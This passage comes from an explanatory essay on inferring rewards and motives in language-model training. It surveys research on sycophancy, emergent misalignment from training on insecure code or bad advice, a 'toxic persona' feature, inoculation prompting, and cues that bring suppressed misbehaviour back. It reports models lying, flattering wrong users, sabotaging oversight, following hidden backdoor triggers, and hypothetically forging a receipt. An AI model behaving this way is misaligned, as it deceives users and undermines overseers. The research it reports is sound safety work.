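Raters' incentives affect the learned reward in the same way. A rater paid per comparison has little reason to look up a scholarship and may pick whichever answer sounds more confident. The formula then assigns a higher reward to confident answers, as if people wanted confidence, much as the observer who didn't know about the superior's threat concluded that the official loved money.

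Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, list excessive agreement with users among the behaviours that a poor training signal can produce. In one experiment, they trained a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on arithmetic problems in which the user proposes a solution and the model praises it before working through the problem. The user was always right, so the examples were equally consistent with agreeing only with correct users and agreeing with everybody. After training, the model also tended to confirm wrong solutions. The training examples were demonstrations rather than comparisons, but the ambiguity is the same, and examples with mistaken users would have reduced it.

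### Bad examples that spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests paired with replies that contained unrequested security flaws and did not disclose them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment. If the model had only copied conduct, the training should have made it write bad code and changed little else.

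The effect is easy to reproduce. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, and the subtle ones caused slightly more. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

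Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the bad training. One of the most important corresponded to what they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, mentioned a "bad boy" persona in those steps.

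Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, using a program that gave higher scores to wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the scores could hardly have taught the model a whole character. They suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents. If so, the character probably comes from the human writing that the model first learned to imitate, which fits part of Russell's account.

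This resembles a crude inference about motives. An observer who knew only that the official took envelopes might decide that he was a crook and expect him to cheat at cards too. The retrained models similarly generalised from one kind of bad conduct to a bad character, and then behaved like that character themselves.

The experiments may exaggerate the danger in ordinary training, where bad examples are mixed with many good ones. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues' argument that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks that it had learned to cheat on, and found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. They also found that about 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

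That repair may be less complete than it looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model passed the standard tests, but when asked to format its answers like computer code, it still gave misaligned ones 0.41% of the time, about ten times its rate without that cue. Preventing the bad behaviour from spreading is also difficult. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a comparison of several changes to the training method, none of which kept the behaviour perfectly confined to its original subject.

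### Giving a reason for the bad behaviour

In a control relevant to the official's case, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers proposed that the new requests gave a legitimate reason for the code, so the examples no longer implied that its writer was malicious.

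In October 2025 two groups turned this idea into a training method called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added one instruction to every bad example, telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, and removed the instruction before testing. This greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and a set of odd but harmless opinions about art and music. The method limited how far the bad behaviour spread, but the models still wrote insecure code.

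This effect can be selective. In a simpler experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When they stated in the training prompt that the model always speaks Spanish, it later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

The prompt has to describe the bad behaviour. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code, but not the flaws in it, did not prevent the misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that best produced a bad behaviour before training were generally the best at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five tests. Small changes in wording can also matter. In the arithmetic experiment, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced flattery, but "respond as if" worked much less well.

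*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical account. Let $q$ be the pattern of answers that a flawed training signal favours, $C_0$ a neutral prompt and $C_s$ a prompt that requests the bad behaviour. The reward implied by training under the neutral prompt is

$$r_{\text{obs}}=\lambda\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_0)}$$

apart from a constant for each request. Training the same answers under the other prompt leaves only

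$$r_{\text{obs}}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_s)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_0)}$$

Suppose training favours a bad answer 90% of the time. The original model gives that answer 5% of the time under the neutral prompt and 80% when the prompt requests it. Switching from the neutral prompt to the requesting one lowers the answer's implied reward from $2.89\lambda$ to $0.12\lambda$, because the prompt already accounts for nearly all of the behaviour and leaves little for training to change.

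An observer who knows about the official's superior does the same subtraction. The coerced official acts as if a bribe were worth 2 units to him. Subtracting the 3 units he would lose by refusing gives the bribe's true value to him, $-1$.

### Where the comparison with the bribe fails

The superior's threat is a real fact about the passport office and helps excuse the official, whereas the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is neither true nor an excuse. The prompt worked even for the opinions about art, where there was nothing to excuse. Tan and colleagues suggest that it works by making the examples less surprising, so that training changes the model as a whole less. If they are right, a made-up reason can be as useful as a true one in training, but it would be a serious mistake to judge officials by that rule.

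The explanation also becomes a cue for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tested models that appeared well behaved after various treatments, and added cues that resembled the training data:

| Training of GPT-4.1 | Cue in the test | Bad behaviour without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | Format the answer like computer code | At most 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
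| Insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | The answer is for a class | Near 0% misaligned | 7.1% misaligned |
| Answers that match Hitler's biography, with a prompt to adopt an unexpected character in role-play | The same prompt | Almost never claims to be Hitler | Nearly always claims to be Hitler |

In the last case, even a prompt that forbade unexpected characters sometimes produced Hitler. This is like an official who learns that bribes are excusable under a corrupt superior, then takes them whenever anyone mentions a superior, even to say that he has left. The results vary considerably between models. With the classroom cue, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned from GPT-4o trained on the code for legitimate purposes.

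Developers can reduce this problem but have not removed it. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on another model's false answers, the original prompt produced 21.6% misaligned answers, compared with 11.6% when they trained it on false answers it had generated itself. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model a new word to mark quarantined examples. Mentioning the word later raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on test questions close to the training data, and denying that it applied often had a similar effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a new prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one the training prompt produced. This is a correlation, but it could help developers find dangerous prompts before users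 do.

Some of the benefit may have nothing to do with explanations. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) attributes part of it to training with any fixed prompt and then testing without that prompt. This cannot explain all of the benefit, since irrelevant prompts worked much worse in experiments by Tan's and Wichers's groups. The question matters in practice because Anthropic has reported using the method to train its Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also cites a finding that the method gives only partial protection when a model learns to cheat through reinforcement learning.

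### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A few researchers apply IRL to language models more directly. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, introduce a method called PARED, which learns a reward function that people can read. It has four steps:

1. Describe every answer by eight numbers, which cover its helpfulness, harmlessness, length and mix of topics.
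2. Train a simple discriminator $D$ to tell the expert's answers from the model's own, using only these numbers.
3. Reward the model by $\log D$, so that it earns more when an answer looks like the expert's.
4. Retrain the discriminator as the model changes, and repeat.

Despite the paper's title, the expert was another language model, GPT-5.1, which wrote separate answers for adults and children. Wiliński and colleagues used them to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. A third language model judged the results against the original Qwen. The table shows how often the trained version won, leaving out ties:

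| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

So adding the inferred reward to copying helped, and with few demonstrations the inferred reward did better than copying alone. With 4,000 demonstrations, copying followed by maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached only 73.8%, which suggests that the discriminator had learned how the expert balanced these qualities. But the result did not carry over well to another model, Gemma 3-4B, where copying followed by PARED won 61.8% of the time and copying followed by maximising the two scores won 75.9%.

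Wiliński and colleagues could read the reward function, which helped them explain a failure in one experiment. When they stopped updating the discriminator, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words). The discriminator's weights showed that it had learned to treat length as a mark of the expert. With regular updates, the average stayed near 648 tokens. Updating made little difference when they left length out of the description, so most of the benefit of updating probably came from stopping the model from exploiting length.

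PARED infers what the expert wants only in a loose sense, because its reward measures how the expert differs from the current model. In the official's case, a discriminator that compares him with a machine that takes 26.9% of bribes gives taking a bribe 1 unit more reward than refusing. If the machine takes half of them, the difference is 0.53. If it takes 73.1%, as he does, the discriminator can't distinguish them and the difference is 0, although he wants the bribe as much as ever. Wiliński and colleagues themselves call the method adversarial imitation learning. Also, no amount of data could reveal that the official cares about the school fee unless the eight numbers included something about it.

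### Recognising a motive and acting on it

A system can recognise something about a person, or about itself, without acting differently. In one of Wiliński and colleagues' test conversations, meant for a child, the user asked how to use a pipe and then an animal as a weapon. The original Qwen replied that using animals as weapons was unethical and mostly illegal, but then suggested using the pipe as a club. Tan and colleagues mention earlier work on models trained to misbehave when they see a hidden trigger. Those models agreed that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message, but they still followed that pattern.

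*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) separates inferring what another agent is doing from acting on that inference. Its program, which is not a language model, had already learned to collect food on a small grid. It then watched another agent walk to a particular edge while a decoy wandered at random, and had to work out the agent's policy without being told which of the two was the agent. Kuhn and colleagues tested the program by having it play the agent's game, and it performed almost as well as the agent. This shows that the program can pick out purposeful behaviour, but the test still rewards copying. The paper leaves it to later work to combine the other agent's policy with the program's own.

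The official's story could test a language model on both points. A researcher would describe his circumstances and what he did after the waiver, and ask how likely it is that he only ever wanted the schooling paid for:

| Facts in the story | Probability of schooling |
|---|---|
| He refuses five envelopes | 0.987 |
| He takes five, and refusing costs him nothing | 0.003 |
| He takes five, and his superior dismisses anyone who refuses | 0.225 |
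| He takes five, and believes a threat that is really a bluff | 0.225 |

These figures assume the same starting probabilities and payoffs as before, so checking whether the model ranks the cases correctly would be fairer than checking its exact numbers. A model that confused the facts with the official's beliefs would treat the bluff like the case in which refusing carries no penalty. The researcher would also need to vary the details, because a model could get a familiar story right by reproducing the endings of similar ones.

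The researcher could then let the model act, offering it a scholarship form, a transfer request and a false receipt that would hide the bribe. One model might correctly explain that the official took the bribe out of love for his children, and still write the receipt because he asked for it. Another might file the transfer request without knowing why he took the money, because people in its training data usually advise that.
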